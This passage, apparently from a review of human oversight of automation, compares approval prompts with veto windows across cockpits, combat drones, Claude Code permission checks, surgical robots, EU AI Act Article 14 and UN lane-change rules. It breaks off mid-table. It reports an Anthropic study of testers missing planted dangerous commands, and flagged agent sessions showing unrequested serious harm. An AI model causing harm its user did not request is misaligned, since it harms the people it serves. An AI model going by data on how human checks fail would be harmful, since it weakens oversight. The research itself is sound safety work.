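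Some conflicts were in the goal. A clearance might contradict another restriction on the flight or be impossible to follow, as with an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. Other conflicts were in the implementation, where the clearance was sound but the automation did less or more than the pilot expected, or carried it out in an undesirable way.

The pilots often failed to notice the conflict and so let the action go ahead. They did worse under time pressure and particularly badly on implementation conflicts. They were most likely to miss a conflict when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attributed these failures to poor feedback from the automation and the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do, based on the pilots' performance and what they said as they worked.

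Olson's 2001 review gives an example of automation doing too much. When a pilot entered a new landing runway, some flight computers deleted all the altitude restrictions on the approach, because a new runway often means landing from the opposite direction. If the new runway was parallel to the old one, the restrictions still applied and air traffic control expected the pilot to follow them, but pilots often didn't notice the deletion.

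Olson attributes such misses to the way pilots monitor modern cockpits. They check particular instruments to confirm that the automation is doing what they expect, rather than scanning all of them. Such checks reveal missing steps but often miss extra ones. The inspection robot's supervisor could easily do the same, confirming that the detour reaches the next gauge but overlooking a second leg through the loading bay. A display could help by marking everything in the proposal that the supervisor did not ask for.

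Olson also describes a 1999 simulator study, apparently the same experiment, in which some pilots had a system that loaded each clearance into the flight computer automatically. They knew less about the aircraft's current state than pilots without it and were less likely to notice a clearance to "descend" to a higher altitude. When the aircraft began to climb, they reacted late or looked for a fault in the autopilot. Pilots without automatic loading presumably had to read a clearance more closely to enter it.

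Olson (1999) found in his doctoral dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, that pilots who highly trusted air traffic control were worse at detecting conflicts, possibly because they took the controller's instructions as given. But pilots with little trust in the automation also tended to detect conflicts poorly. Telling supervisors to be suspicious of a robot may therefore do little to help them spot its mistakes.

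Unlike the pilots, whose main difficulty was that they could not see the mistake, operators of simulated combat drones had stopped looking for mistakes. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) describes work by Dunlap and colleagues (2006) in which the drones proposed targets and routes, and the operator could accept a plan, reject it or submit another. Dunlap and colleagues tested groups of four, six and eight drones. In one experiment, the operators began "automatically accepting the usually correct proposals", and under the higher levels of automation the drones destroyed more objects that were not targets. The final design limited each operator to four drones.

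A smaller group means fewer questions, and so less work for the operator. Cummings and colleagues point out that an operator who must approve everything can become overloaded, and that performance under approval can fall sharply as workload rises. In some drone experiments, though, approval did better than a veto window, so they don't conclude that it is useless.

### One dangerous command

The largest known test of approval involved software agents, not robots. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, traditionally asked for the user's permission before running a command. In August 2026 the company changed the default for most subscribers to an automated check that lets safe commands through and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the experiment the company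 ran before the change.

A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. The testers stopped 143 of them, or 13.6%. Given the same commands, an automated check stopped 937, or 89%.

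The testers added almost nothing to the check, stopping only six commands that it let through and approving 800 that it stopped. If every command had needed to pass both the check and the testers, the total stopped would have risen from 937 to 943, and 110 would still have gone ahead.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one planted command, so those who saw it late had spent the whole session approving ordinary requests. Fatigue and habit are the obvious explanation, but people who click through prompts quickly also reach 50 sooner, which could account for some of the drop.

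In ordinary use, people reject 3% of Claude Code's single requests but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. These figures don't measure how often people catch harmful actions, since most single requests are probably harmless and a user may reject a perfectly safe plan because they wanted something else. Still, the gap suggests that people engage more with a plan than with the hundredth command. Plans come up less often, and users can compare them with what they had in mind. A robot that asks once about its whole round may get a more considered answer than one that asks at every door.

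People who are asked for approval too often also find ways to stop the requests. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. If a plant's robot asks too often, staff may end up approving all detours in advance, and the robot would no longer wait for approval as its manual describes.

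Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to show that fewer interruptions are safe. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, the kind the check is meant to stop, and the company does not report how many harmless commands the check or the testers stopped in the experiment. The testers may also have been less careful than they would be at work, because they were using an environment built for the study, where a bad command could not damage anything of theirs.

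Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. The users were working on their own projects, but an AI model graded the sessions, and the two groups of sessions may have differed in other ways. Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

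The loss of attention probably carries over to robots, since Dunlap's drone operators showed a very similar loss, but its size may differ. Programmers answer dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, while a supervisor who gets five questions a night is more like a programmer at the start of a session than at the end, although stopping 17% of dangerous commands is still a poor result. Supervisors may also find it easier to picture a robot arm hitting a shelf than to work out what a line of code will delete.

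There is less reason to expect the 89% figure to apply to robots. An automated check on a computer command can examine the exact command about to run. A check on a robot's detour that relies on the robot's own sensors would miss the oil on the storeroom floor, just as the robot did. To catch the oil, the check would need a separate source of information, such as the plant's maintenance records.

### Sound advice that experts refused

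False rejections are hard to count at work because nobody finds out whether a refused detour would have succeeded. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes a way around this. Sixteen air traffic controllers from Shannon, Ireland, first worked through short simulated scenarios by hand, each with two aircraft on course to pass too close. In the fourth week they returned to the same conflicts, now disguised with a rotated map and renamed entry and exit points. An "automated" adviser suggested a solution, and they had fifteen seconds to accept or reject it.

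The adviser's suggestions were recorded solutions, half of them the controller's own from earlier and half a colleague's, which were different but workable. In some runs, a suggestion expired if the controller didn't answer in time, and in others it was carried out. The controllers usually answered within about six seconds and seldom let the time run out. Westin found no difference between the two arrangements and combined their results.

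The controllers accepted 337 of 512 suggestions, or 65.8%. Every suggestion would have worked, so the other 34% were false rejections. The controllers accepted 57% of their colleagues' solutions and 75% of their own, rejecting 64 of the 256 they had chosen themselves a few weeks before. They reported afterwards that they had not recognised the replays.

Not all of these refusals were ordinary mistakes, because the experimenters had told the controllers that the advice would always solve the conflict, though not necessarily in the best way, and had encouraged them to find solutions they preferred. Refusing also had few consequences for them. A supervisor whose every refusal leaves a robot standing in a corridor would probably refuse less often.

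Some of the disagreement came from the controllers' own inconsistency. Westin later analysed how they and the participants in two further studies had solved repeated conflicts by hand. They were consistent about the broad approach, such as whether one aircraft should pass in front of another or behind it, but not about details such as turning left or right. A robot that learns from refusals by treating each one as proof of a bad proposal would therefore be learning partly from chance variation in people's choices.

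Dislike of machines seems to explain less. In one of the further studies, five experienced controllers received advice labelled as from either a person or a computer. They said in questionnaires that they preferred the human adviser, but their decisions in the simulator showed no such preference. With only five people, a small bias could have gone unnoticed.

The controllers accepted 75% of suggestions in heavy traffic and 57% in light traffic. They took longer to reject a suggestion (6.9 seconds) than to accept one (4.7 seconds). Westin suggests that under time pressure they did not fully evaluate the advice. All the advice in the experiment was sound, so this did no harm, but the same haste would have let wrong advice through. A low false rejection rate can therefore come from good judgement or from not checking the advice, and the two can be distinguished only by measuring the same supervisors'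 catch rate.

### Surgeons and suturing robots

Approval is most likely to work when the robot makes few proposals, the work can pause, and the person approving could do the job unaided. Surgery often meets all three conditions. One decision may cover a whole row of stitches, and the surgeon can see the tissue and recognize a bad row.

The best-known example is the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot, or STAR, which sews together the cut ends of an intestine. Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2022) describe its keyhole version in *Autonomous robotic laparoscopic surgery for intestinal anastomosis*. The software images the tissue and proposes alternative stitching plans, the operator selects one, and the robot carries it out. If the tissue deforms too much, the software prompts the operator to request a new plan, so that the robot does not continue with one approved for the tissue's earlier shape.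 In tests on artificial tissue and operations on four pigs, STAR placed its stitches more consistently than expert surgeons did.

Saeidi and colleagues measured the quality of the sewing. They did not insert bad plans to see whether the operator would reject them, so the results show that a robot can do excellent work when an operator approves its plans, but not how much the approval contributed.

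A similar division of labour is now used on patients. Hydros, a robot from Procept BioRobotics that US regulators cleared in 2024, removes excess prostate tissue with a jet of water. Its software proposes an outline of the tissue to remove on an ultrasound image, and the surgeon can correct the outline before the jet starts. The surgeon is familiar with the anatomy in the image, can edit the proposal as well as refuse it, and reviews only a few proposals in an operation.

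Other research is moving away from approval. In *SRT-H*, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a robot on videos of operations to clip and cut the duct and artery of the gallbladder, a task of 17 steps. In tests on eight gallbladders removed from pigs, the robot succeeded every time and corrected its own errors without anyone approving the steps. A person could still correct it by speaking while it worked. Asking for approval before each step would have given a surgeon more chances to prevent a mistake, but also more of the routine questions that people stop reading. In a living patient, each pause would also have prolonged the time under anaesthetic.

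### What Article 14 asks of the overseer

European law will require something like real approval for some of these machines. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk, in proportion to their risks and autonomy. The European Commission's online copy of *Article 14* lists what the overseer must be able to do: understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it for unexpected behaviour, interpret its output correctly, "remain aware" of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse the output. The copy at activemind.legal includes the last item, the power to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

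The list covers understanding and the freedom to refuse, but not having enough time to judge. It includes awareness of automation bias but sets no minimum share of errors that supervisors must catch, so a provider could warn them about the bias in the manual and still send them two hundred prompts a day. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, also criticizes the Act for concentrating on the companies that provide AI systems and so not dealing adequately with design and context as causes of the bias.

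These requirements are not yet binding. Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had since published one standard, on quality management. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I.

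The 2026 regulation took machinery, which includes many robots, out of the AI Act's full high-risk regime to avoid an overlap with the EU's separate Machinery Regulation. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the protection moves to the Machinery Regulation. The Commission has to add requirements there that reflect the AI Act's own, including those on human oversight, and they must apply by the same date, 2 August 2028.

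## A limited time to veto before the robot acts

A robot that needs approval can stand idle for hours because its supervisor is away. A veto window limits that wait to a countdown, which suits work where most proposals are sound and delays are harmful. But the robot will carry out a wrong proposal if the supervisor doesn't object in time.

### Three delays behind one countdown

Three delays determine whether a veto window is long enough, though a manual may give only a single figure, such as ten seconds. The first is the wait between the robot's announcement and its first movement, which the designer sets. The second is the time the supervisor needs to notice the announcement, look at the evidence and decide. The third is the time it takes the communication link to carry the picture to the supervisor and the veto back to the robot.

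Suppose the inspection robot announces its detour with a ten-second countdown. The picture takes a second and a half to reach the control room, and a veto takes as long to return. The supervisor is watching another screen and notices the message after four seconds, which leaves three seconds to judge whether the storeroom is safe. The volunteers at Brown University needed at least 12 seconds to judge a single arm movement, and Westin's air traffic controllers usually took about six seconds on each suggestion. A team that tests the robot on the office network, with a colleague already watching the screen, would find ten seconds generous.

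Engineers can deal with a slow link by starting the countdown only when the supervisor's screen confirms that the message has appeared, and by adding time for the veto to return. A fixed allowance may not be enough on a mobile network, such as those used by remote staff who advise driverless taxis, because the lag varies. A signal between Earth and Mars can take about twenty minutes each way, and a veto window would then have to last more than forty minutes for anyone on Earth to use it.

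None of this helps a supervisor who is looking away or whose display doesn't show the oil on the floor. A longer countdown may help someone who notices a mistake late, but not someone who has no way of seeing it.

### When nobody answers

If the person doesn't respond before the veto window closes, the robot acts. Holding its position or moving to a safe state could be better, depending on the drawbacks of each option.

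Suppose one detour in fifty is wrong, and a wrong one causes a loss of 1,000, in whatever unit the plant uses for damage and lost time. If nobody answers and the robot acts, the average loss is 20 per detour. If it holds, it avoids the bad detour but also gives up the 49 good ones, so holding is better only when the loss from missing a good detour is less than about 20.4. That may well be true for a round of routine gauge readings, but it is less likely if the robot was on its way to check a gas alarm.

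Holding is harmless only if nothing else changes while the robot waits. A robot that stops halfway across a road blocks traffic, and one that freezes in a doorway during a fire alarm blocks the way out. A hovering drone uses up its battery while it waits for an answer, and a fixed-wing drone can't stop in the air at all. Even in an empty corridor, the readings on the gauges ahead may be getting worse.

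When the robot proposes an action to make a situation safe, it should go ahead even if the operator doesn't respond. In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, Cummings and colleagues give the example of shutting down a nuclear reactor that is close to a dangerous state. Time is short, the harm from waiting is enormous, and an unnecessary shutdown is far less harmful than a missed one. They consider the same arrangement dangerous in military command, where the situation is much less certain and operators are prone to automation bias.

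A safe state works well as a default if the robot can reach it without help, but getting there is another action that nobody has checked. A robot that backs out of the storeroom after losing contact may cross the same patch of oil it failed to detect on the way in. The safe action also changes along the route, so a sensible design sets the default by location. The robot stops if it is in the corridor, moves clear if it is in the doorway, and finishes crossing if it is on the road.

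### How long should the window be?

A longer veto window gives the supervisor a better chance to catch a mistake, but it also delays good proposals. A simple model illustrates this tradeoff with invented numbers, though nobody has fitted it to a real robot.

A proposal is wrong with probability e, and a wrong one that goes ahead costs L. Each second of waiting costs c. The supervisor catches nothing in the first t0 seconds, which cover the link's lag and the time it takes to notice the message. After that, the catch rate rises quickly at first and then levels off towards a ceiling, d:

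catch rate = d × (1 − exp(−(T − t0) / k)) for a window of T seconds, with T greater than t0

The constant k describes how fast the supervisor works. In every k seconds, they find about 63% of the errors that they could find but have not found yet. The ceiling d covers the errors that no amount of time would reveal, and the occasions when the supervisor isn't there. The expected cost of a proposal is then

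e × L × (1 − catch rate) + c × T

An extra second of waiting always costs c. What it saves shrinks as the window grows, because fewer catchable errors remain. The best window ends when the two are equal, which gives

T = t0 + k × ln(e × L × d / (c × k))

With e = 0.02, L = 1,000, d = 0.9, k = 4 seconds, t0 = 2 seconds and c = 0.5, the best window is about 10.8 seconds, which reduces the expected loss from 20 to about 9.4.

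| Window | Catch rate | Cost of waiting | Cost of missed errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 2 seconds | 0% | 1.0 | 20.0 | 21.0 |
| 5 seconds | 47% | 2.5 | 10.5 | 13.0 |
| 10.8 seconds | 80% | 5.4 | 4.0 | 9.4 |
| 20 seconds | 89% | 10.0 | 2.2 | 12.2 |
| 30 seconds | 90% | 15.0 | 2.0 | 17.0 |

A two-second window is worse than none, since the robot waits but the supervisor doesn't have time to respond. A window five seconds shorter than the best value gives a penalty of about 11.9, compared with about 10.5 for one five seconds longer, so it is safer to err on the long side. Doubling the harm L lengthens the best window by only 2.8 seconds, because the supervisor has already noticed most of the catchable errors by then. Two extra seconds of link lag lengthen the best window by two seconds and raise the penalty to 10.4.

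If each second of waiting adds too much loss, the robot does better to act at once than to offer a veto window. With c = 2, the best window lasts about 5.2 seconds and has an expected loss of 20.5, which is higher than the expected loss of acting at once. With these numbers, the break-even point is a waiting loss of about 1.9 a second. Comparing the best window with acting at once is also a rough first test of whether the robot should ask at all.

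A low ceiling has the same effect. If the display is so poor that d is 0.2 instead of 0.9, then even at the original waiting cost the best window brings the total to 20.4, again slightly worse than no window. By the formula, the robot should then act at once, but only because the formula compares acting now with acting later. It leaves out the option of requiring approval before the robot acts, which may be far better when mistakes are serious and the supervisor can't see them in the time allowed.

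The model also leaves out sound proposals that the supervisor stops by mistake. It treats d as fixed, although people catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer, so making the robot more reliable could lower the catch rate. It assumes that the scene stays the same during the countdown, although a forklift could arrive in the eighth second. Because the model uses an average, it can also obscure the risk of an accident that the plant could not survive, and a plant should not accept that risk to save time.

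The veto window can delay the robot less than its length suggests. A supervisor who presses "go ahead" after four seconds ends the wait early. The robot can also announce its next action before it finishes the current one. If it sends its message while still walking towards the pallet, the supervisor can use that time to decide without holding up the robot.

### Too early to justify, too late to carry out

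The model assumes that a supervisor who spots a mistake knows what to do about it. Pressing stop may be enough for a single robot in a corridor. When many machines are moving and none can simply halt, the supervisor must also decide how much to take over.

Dekker and Woods examined that decision in 1999 using free flight, a proposal for air traffic control in which pilots would choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft, while controllers on the ground would step in only when something went wrong. No such system existed, so the researchers staged a future incident. They gathered four working controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher around a radar picture, and prepared them with mock pages from future handbooks.

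Two streams of air traffic were crossing when one aircraft lost its radio, just after reporting that it was starting to climb. Its altitude reporting had also failed, so nobody could tell how high it was. Nobody knew whether it would head for the nearest airport or continue to its home base.

One controller wanted to take direct control of all the incoming aircraft and space them five miles apart. The others objected that this would be "a mad scramble" and might take up twice the airspace needed. Asking every pilot to announce each move in advance would overwhelm the controller with messages. Taking over only the leading aircraft would mix controlled and uncontrolled traffic, which the group thought could make matters worse. A general warning was little use because nobody knew where the silent aircraft was heading. One controller eventually asked whether they had to do anything, and the group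 did not agree on any of the options.

The form an intervention could take depended largely on its timing. An early one had to be broad because it was not yet clear which aircraft the trouble would affect. It would overload the controller and restrict flights that might never have been in danger. Waiting would show which aircraft mattered, but by then the situation would already be going wrong, and there would be time only for detailed orders to a few of them. Dekker and Woods call this a double bind, because early intervention is hard to justify and late intervention is hard to carry out.

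An automatic alarm moves the choice of when to intervene into the software. If the threshold is low, the alarm flags conflicts that an air traffic controller who knows more about the traffic would dismiss, and if it is high, the controller has to take over in the middle of an emergency. Dekker and Woods add that such a system has only two modes, fully automatic before the alarm and fully manual after it, with no stage at which person and machine work on the problem together.

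Supervisors may not learn where to set the balance from experience either. From talking to practitioners, Dekker and Woods expected that controllers who intervened late would think "that was close" and intervene earlier the next time. But when controllers intervene early, they can't see whether they needed to. They would gradually regain confidence and wait longer, until another close call restarted the cycle. People who veto a robot's detours have the same difficulty.

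The study was exploratory, with one group of six people, a still picture and no time limit. Their indecision is more telling because a real emergency would have given them less time. But they had never practised the job, and sessions of this kind cannot support the claim that training could not remove the dilemma. In other incidents, controllers found some lighter interventions workable. For instance, telling aircraft in general where not to go was easier than directing each one, and was sometimes enough.

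Dekker and Woods recommend that the machine report how much difficulty it is having with a task while it can still handle it. In the plant, the robot might tell the supervisor that its footing is getting less certain, well before it has a detour to propose. The supervisor could then look at the storeroom before any countdown started. Such reports have to be rare enough to stay readable, so a designer has to decide which difficulties are worth reporting.

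### The Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot air defence missiles shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Cummings and colleagues, who date the events to 2004, cite them as an example of automation bias under a veto window. In their account, the system was operating under management by exception, and the operators had "approximately 15 seconds" to veto its decision. The displays were confusing and often wrong, and the operators admitted that they lacked training in a very complex system. Cummings and colleagues therefore find it unsurprising that nobody used the veto.

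That reading depends on what set off each launch. If the missiles fired because fifteen seconds passed without an objection, a system that held fire unless someone approved would have saved both aircraft. If a crew member ordered the launch after the system misidentified a friendly aircraft, the crew was in practice already approving launches, and a different default would have changed nothing. Cummings and colleagues cite laboratory evidence that people tend to approve recommendations from unreliable computers, which fits the second possibility at least as well as the first. Their short account doesn't establish which one happened, so the fifteen-second limit is better taken as a description of how the system was set up than as an established cause of the deaths.

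On either reading, more time would have helped only if the crews had something to check the computer's identification against. A crew whose only evidence is a wrong symbol on a screen can catch few errors, and a thirty-second countdown would not have given it more evidence. The crews also had no safe default until someone knew what the target was, because holding fire is safe if it is a friendly aircraft but could be fatal if it is an incoming missile.

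### Lane changes that the car starts

Cars are the case where regulators have written rules for a veto window. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that steer, brake and accelerate while a driver supervises and remains responsible. It applies in the European Union and Japan, among other places, but not in the United States.

The regulation sorts manoeuvres such as lane changes by who starts them. In a driver-initiated manoeuvre, the driver tells the car to change lane unprompted. In a driver-confirmed manoeuvre, the car proposes the change and waits for the driver's approval. Even then, the car must establish that the new lane is clear and that the reason for the change still exists before it moves. In a system-initiated manoeuvre, the car gives notice and then changes lane unless the driver prevents it, which gives the driver a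 veto window.

One car can therefore use all three defaults when the driver is silent. If the driver doesn't confirm a proposed lane change, the car stays in its lane. If the driver doesn't object to a system-initiated one, it goes ahead. If the driver stops responding altogether, the car must bring itself to a safe stop. Stopping in a fast lane would be dangerous, so on a highway, a car with driver-confirmed or system-initiated lane changes must also be able to move to a slower or emergency lane first, where that is possible and safe.

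That last default can take up to 18 seconds to start. After the driver has looked away for five seconds, the car must alert the driver. It then has up to three seconds to make the alert more insistent, and up to ten more before it must begin the stop. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 650 metres in that time.

### Three seconds' notice

The 2024 text requires the car to inform the driver of a system-initiated lane change at least three seconds ahead "where possible". People commonly describe this as a veto window of at least three seconds, but the qualifier means the driver may get less. A separate rule requires the car to signal for three seconds before it starts to cross the lane marking, to warn other road users, or for less time if national traffic law allows. The two periods can overlap, and neither measures how long a driver takes to decide.

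The original regulation left most of its paragraphs on these manoeuvres empty and marked "Reserved". Futurium's *Who Is in Control?*, an unofficial post on a European Commission discussion site, describes a firmer rule in the first set of amendments. By that account, the car must give at least three seconds of continuous visual warning, along with a sound or vibration, before it moves sideways, and the driver must be able to reject the change.

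A car at 130 km/h travels about 108 metres in three seconds. In the invented model above, a three-second window would catch only a fifth of the wrong proposals, because noticing the message takes two of those seconds. A driver who is already watching the road should do much better, and can check the next lane in the mirrors without relying on the car's sensors. The Patriot crews may have lacked an independent check like this. The driver can also brake or turn the wheel after the lane change has begun. But three seconds is half the time Westin's controllers usually took to judge a suggestion, even though they were sitting in front of it waiting.

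A driver may also miss part of the notice. The 2024 text forbids the car to start a manoeuvre while it detects that the driver is disengaged, but a driver who has looked away can count as attentive again after looking back for as little as a fifth of a second, if the manufacturer considers that enough for the situation. A driver could therefore look at a phone for most of the three seconds and glance up as the car begins to move. *UN R171* (2026), on the vehicle-regulation website GlobalAutoRegs, summarises a further amendment that would clarify when the car has to check. A UN working party sent the amendment for a vote in November 2026.

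Regulators have also argued about whether such periods are too long. An older rule, UN Regulation 79, allowed up to five seconds between a driver's command and the start of the lane change. In 2019, carmakers proposed a version in which the driver gave a second command within seven seconds, and the Netherlands objected to the longer limit. In 2021, an electric vehicle association asked for up to seven seconds before the car crossed into the next lane. The United Kingdom, Japan and the European Commission supported the request, South Korea wanted even longer, and the Netherlands and Norway opposed it. A gap in traffic can close in seven seconds, so a lane change may no longer be safe by the time the car makes it, even if it was safe when the driver approved it.

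### From motorways to city streets

The first set of amendments, which allowed system-initiated manoeuvres, became binding on 26 September 2025, according to a United Nations notice (2025). A second set extends permission for these manoeuvres to roads other than highways and to periods when the car does not require the driver to keep their hands on the wheel. *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026), by the European Transport Safety Council, a campaigning body, explains that drivers may take their hands off the wheel on motorways but must keep them on it elsewhere.

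In January 2026, China's representative asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's representative raised a similar question. The chair of the task force that wrote the amendments replied that each phase added new uses and was not meant to correct safety failings in the one before. That reply explains why the rules keep changing, but it doesn't provide the evidence China asked about. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) also records Norway's concern that the new text brings assisted driving too close to automated driving, where the system takes responsibility. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle committee adopted the second set of amendments in June.

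Carmakers are ready to use these rules. On 20 November 2026, Mercedes-Benz announced the first German approval for a system that assists the driver along a whole route, including lane changes, turns at junctions and traffic lights. Selected customers in Stuttgart and Munich were to get it from December, and the company expects the wider framework to take effect in January 2027 (Ashby, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz wins German approval for point-to-point assisted driving*). EU governments may vote on Tesla's assisted driving system, possibly on 15 December (ETSC, 2026, *Q&A*).

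The council has opposed lane changes without confirmation since before the first amendments passed. Mütze (2024) gives its fullest statement of the case in *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes*, objecting that drivers would be held responsible for a manoeuvre they neither chose nor approved. He argues that people are bad at watching automation for long periods and get worse as it improves. He discusses a study which suggested that users of Tesla's Autopilot stayed attentive because they had to intervene so often. If that is right, drivers will hardly check a car that almost never changes lane at a bad moment.

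A camera can detect that the driver's eyes are on the road but not that the driver is paying attention to it. Mütze also quotes a report by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body funded by insurers. The report warns, citing other researchers' earlier studies, that drivers who trust such a system too much may see a hazard and still not intervene because they expect the car to deal with it. The institute marks down any assisted driving system that changes lane without the driver's involvement because, it says, nobody knows which safeguards would be enough.

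Drivers would have less time to override these manoeuvres if they were extended to towns. ETSC's *Briefing* (2026) argues that at roundabouts, junctions and pedestrian crossings, a driver has little or no chance to override the car unless they already have a foot on the brake and react very quickly. A driver who misses the notice on a motorway can often still steer back, but a pedestrian at a crossing may be only a few metres away.

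According to Mütze, the industry responds that driver monitoring will warn people who stop paying attention, and that automatic lane changes have their own benefits. CLEPA, the European association of car-parts suppliers, welcomed the original regulation because it emphasizes keeping drivers engaged and telling them clearly what the system can't do. In the regulation's introduction, the driver's continued involvement is similarly meant to compensate for traffic rules that the car may fail to follow. Mütze replies that the industry has offered no scientific evidence for the benefits, and that automated driving systems that take responsibility could provide the same benefits without relying on a supervisor.

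Mütze's evidence concerns assisted driving in general and doesn't compare confirmed lane changes with unconfirmed ones. Confirming could also become a habit, with drivers pressing the stalk as thoughtlessly as Anthropic's testers approved commands. Requiring confirmation clearly helps when a driver isn't responding at all, because the car stays in its lane, but it may help very little when a driver confirms without looking.

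The second set of amendments requires manufacturers to report safety-critical events to the authorities and to submit regular data. The 2024 text defines these events as collisions that injure someone badly enough to need medical help or that set off an airbag or similar protection. Crash reports can show how often a bad lane change ended in harm. To judge whether the veto works, regulators would also need to know how many bad lane changes the cars announced and how many of those the drivers stopped.

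## Experiments that compare approval with veto

In laboratory experiments, researchers know which of the robot's proposals were wrong, so they can count cases that crash reports leave out. A few researchers have directly compared approval with a veto window, mostly using simulated drones, and their results conflict.

### An early win for approval

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper published the best-known comparison in 2002. Twelve people searched for targets with one, two or four simulated drones. They worked by hand, with an aid that needed their approval, or with an aid that went ahead unless they vetoed it. The aid was right 100% of the time in one version and 95% in another.

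*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* reviews this study and a 2004 sequel, and reports that approval gave better performance, better ratings of situation awareness and more trust than either alternative with up to four drones. When the aid was less reliable, people's trust in it fell as the number of drones rose. They trusted it more when they took an active part in planning and carrying out decisions.

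Accounts of the follow-up experiment conflict. The review counts it as a second result in favor of approval. Reynolds (2009) does too, writing in *The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences* that the veto window led to higher workload and poorer performance. But Cummings and Mitchell, who both also worked on the review, write in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that the follow-up found no difference. The evidence for approval therefore comes mainly from the 2002 experiment, which had twelve participants.

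Cummings and Mitchell also criticise the design of both studies. Running a drone involves keeping it in the air, steering it along a route and managing its mission, and each task can be automated to a different degree. Ruff and her co-authors applied a single level of automation to the whole system, which makes it hard to tell where approval helped.

### Four drones and thirty seconds to object

In an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Cummings and Mitchell kept the automation of flying and navigation constant and varied only the help with the mission. Their twelve volunteers were students, reserve officer trainees and serving military personnel. Each supervised four simulated drones that had to destroy air defences on a strict timetable. After one and a half to two hours of training, everyone ran two half-hour missions, one with 7 unexpected events, such as a new threat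 or a system failure, and the other with 13.

Three people worked with each kind of help:

- The manual group had the timetable as a table of text, and armed and fired the weapons themselves.
- The timeline group had the same information as a coloured chart.
- The recommendation group had the chart, plus warnings of busy periods ahead and suggestions for avoiding them, such as asking for a later strike time.
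- The veto group had the chart, and the computer armed and fired the weapons. Operators had up to 30 seconds to stop each step.

Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) write in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, a longer report on the experiment, that the veto group did best on several measures but destroyed more friendly targets by mistake. The statistics in Cummings and Mitchell's paper support a weaker conclusion. In the quieter mission, the groups' scores did not differ significantly. In the busier one, the recommendation group did worse than the others, and the veto group's score did not differ significantly from those of the manual and timeline groups.

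Cummings and Mitchell treat the recommendation group as their nearest equivalent to approval, and contrast its poor score with the advantage that Ruff and her co-authors found. But that group's computer only gave advice, which is level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, and approval is level 5. The recommendations were also about the timetable, while the vetoes were about weapons, so the recommendation and veto groups differed in much more than what happened if the operator did not respond.

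The recommendation group's problems came mainly from the timetable. Its members kept asking for later strike times, which added to their work. The display marked possible clashes 10 to 15 minutes ahead the same way as likely clashes in the next 5 minutes, and people under pressure treated them all as equally likely. Each suggestion dealt with only one clash and could create another later. A robot that asked for approval one action at a time, without forecasting its supervisor's workload, would avoid most of these problems.

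The veto group scored highest on questions about what was currently happening, though the difference between groups was marginally significant. Its members had fewer actions to perform and so had more time to watch the screens. They were no better than the other groups at predicting what would happen next.

The evidence of automation bias is weaker than the reports suggest. Commanders sometimes cancelled a target by sending a message to a chat window, and an operator who missed or forgot the message could let a drone destroy the target anyway. This happened eight times in the experiment, seven of them in the busier mission. The veto group made more of these mistakes than the timeline and recommendation groups, and Cummings and Mitchell suggest that its members had become content to let the computer handle the weapons. But the manual group, whose members fired every weapon themselves, also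 made more of them than those two groups. The differences were not statistically significant.

Operators in both groups may have made mistakes because they missed a message during a busy mission. The veto box showed whether a drone was about to arm or fire, but the operator had to connect that with a message in another part of the display. Adding "target cancelled" to the box might have prevented more errors than a longer countdown. Cummings and Mitchell nonetheless reasonably conclude that a veto window may be unsuitable for releasing weapons, even if it improves the overall score, but may suit lower-risk work such as reconnaissance.

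### A countdown that almost never ran out

Reynolds ran a much better controlled comparison at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University. The task, the display and the aid were the same under both arrangements, and all 24 participants tried both. Eight were student pilots, eight were training as air traffic controllers and eight were studying human factors, the science of designing systems around people.

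A simulated drone flew a fixed route and took pictures at 15 places. Software drew a red box around any vehicle it classified as a threat and was right 80% of the time. Participants had to check the boxes and correct any mistakes. With approval, the software waited until they accepted or rejected the picture. With the veto window, it processed the picture automatically after 15 seconds unless they answered first or pressed a button to restart the countdown. Participants also had to deal with intruding aircraft and watch a light that showed the drone's condition.

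| Average result | Approval | Veto window |
|---|---|---|
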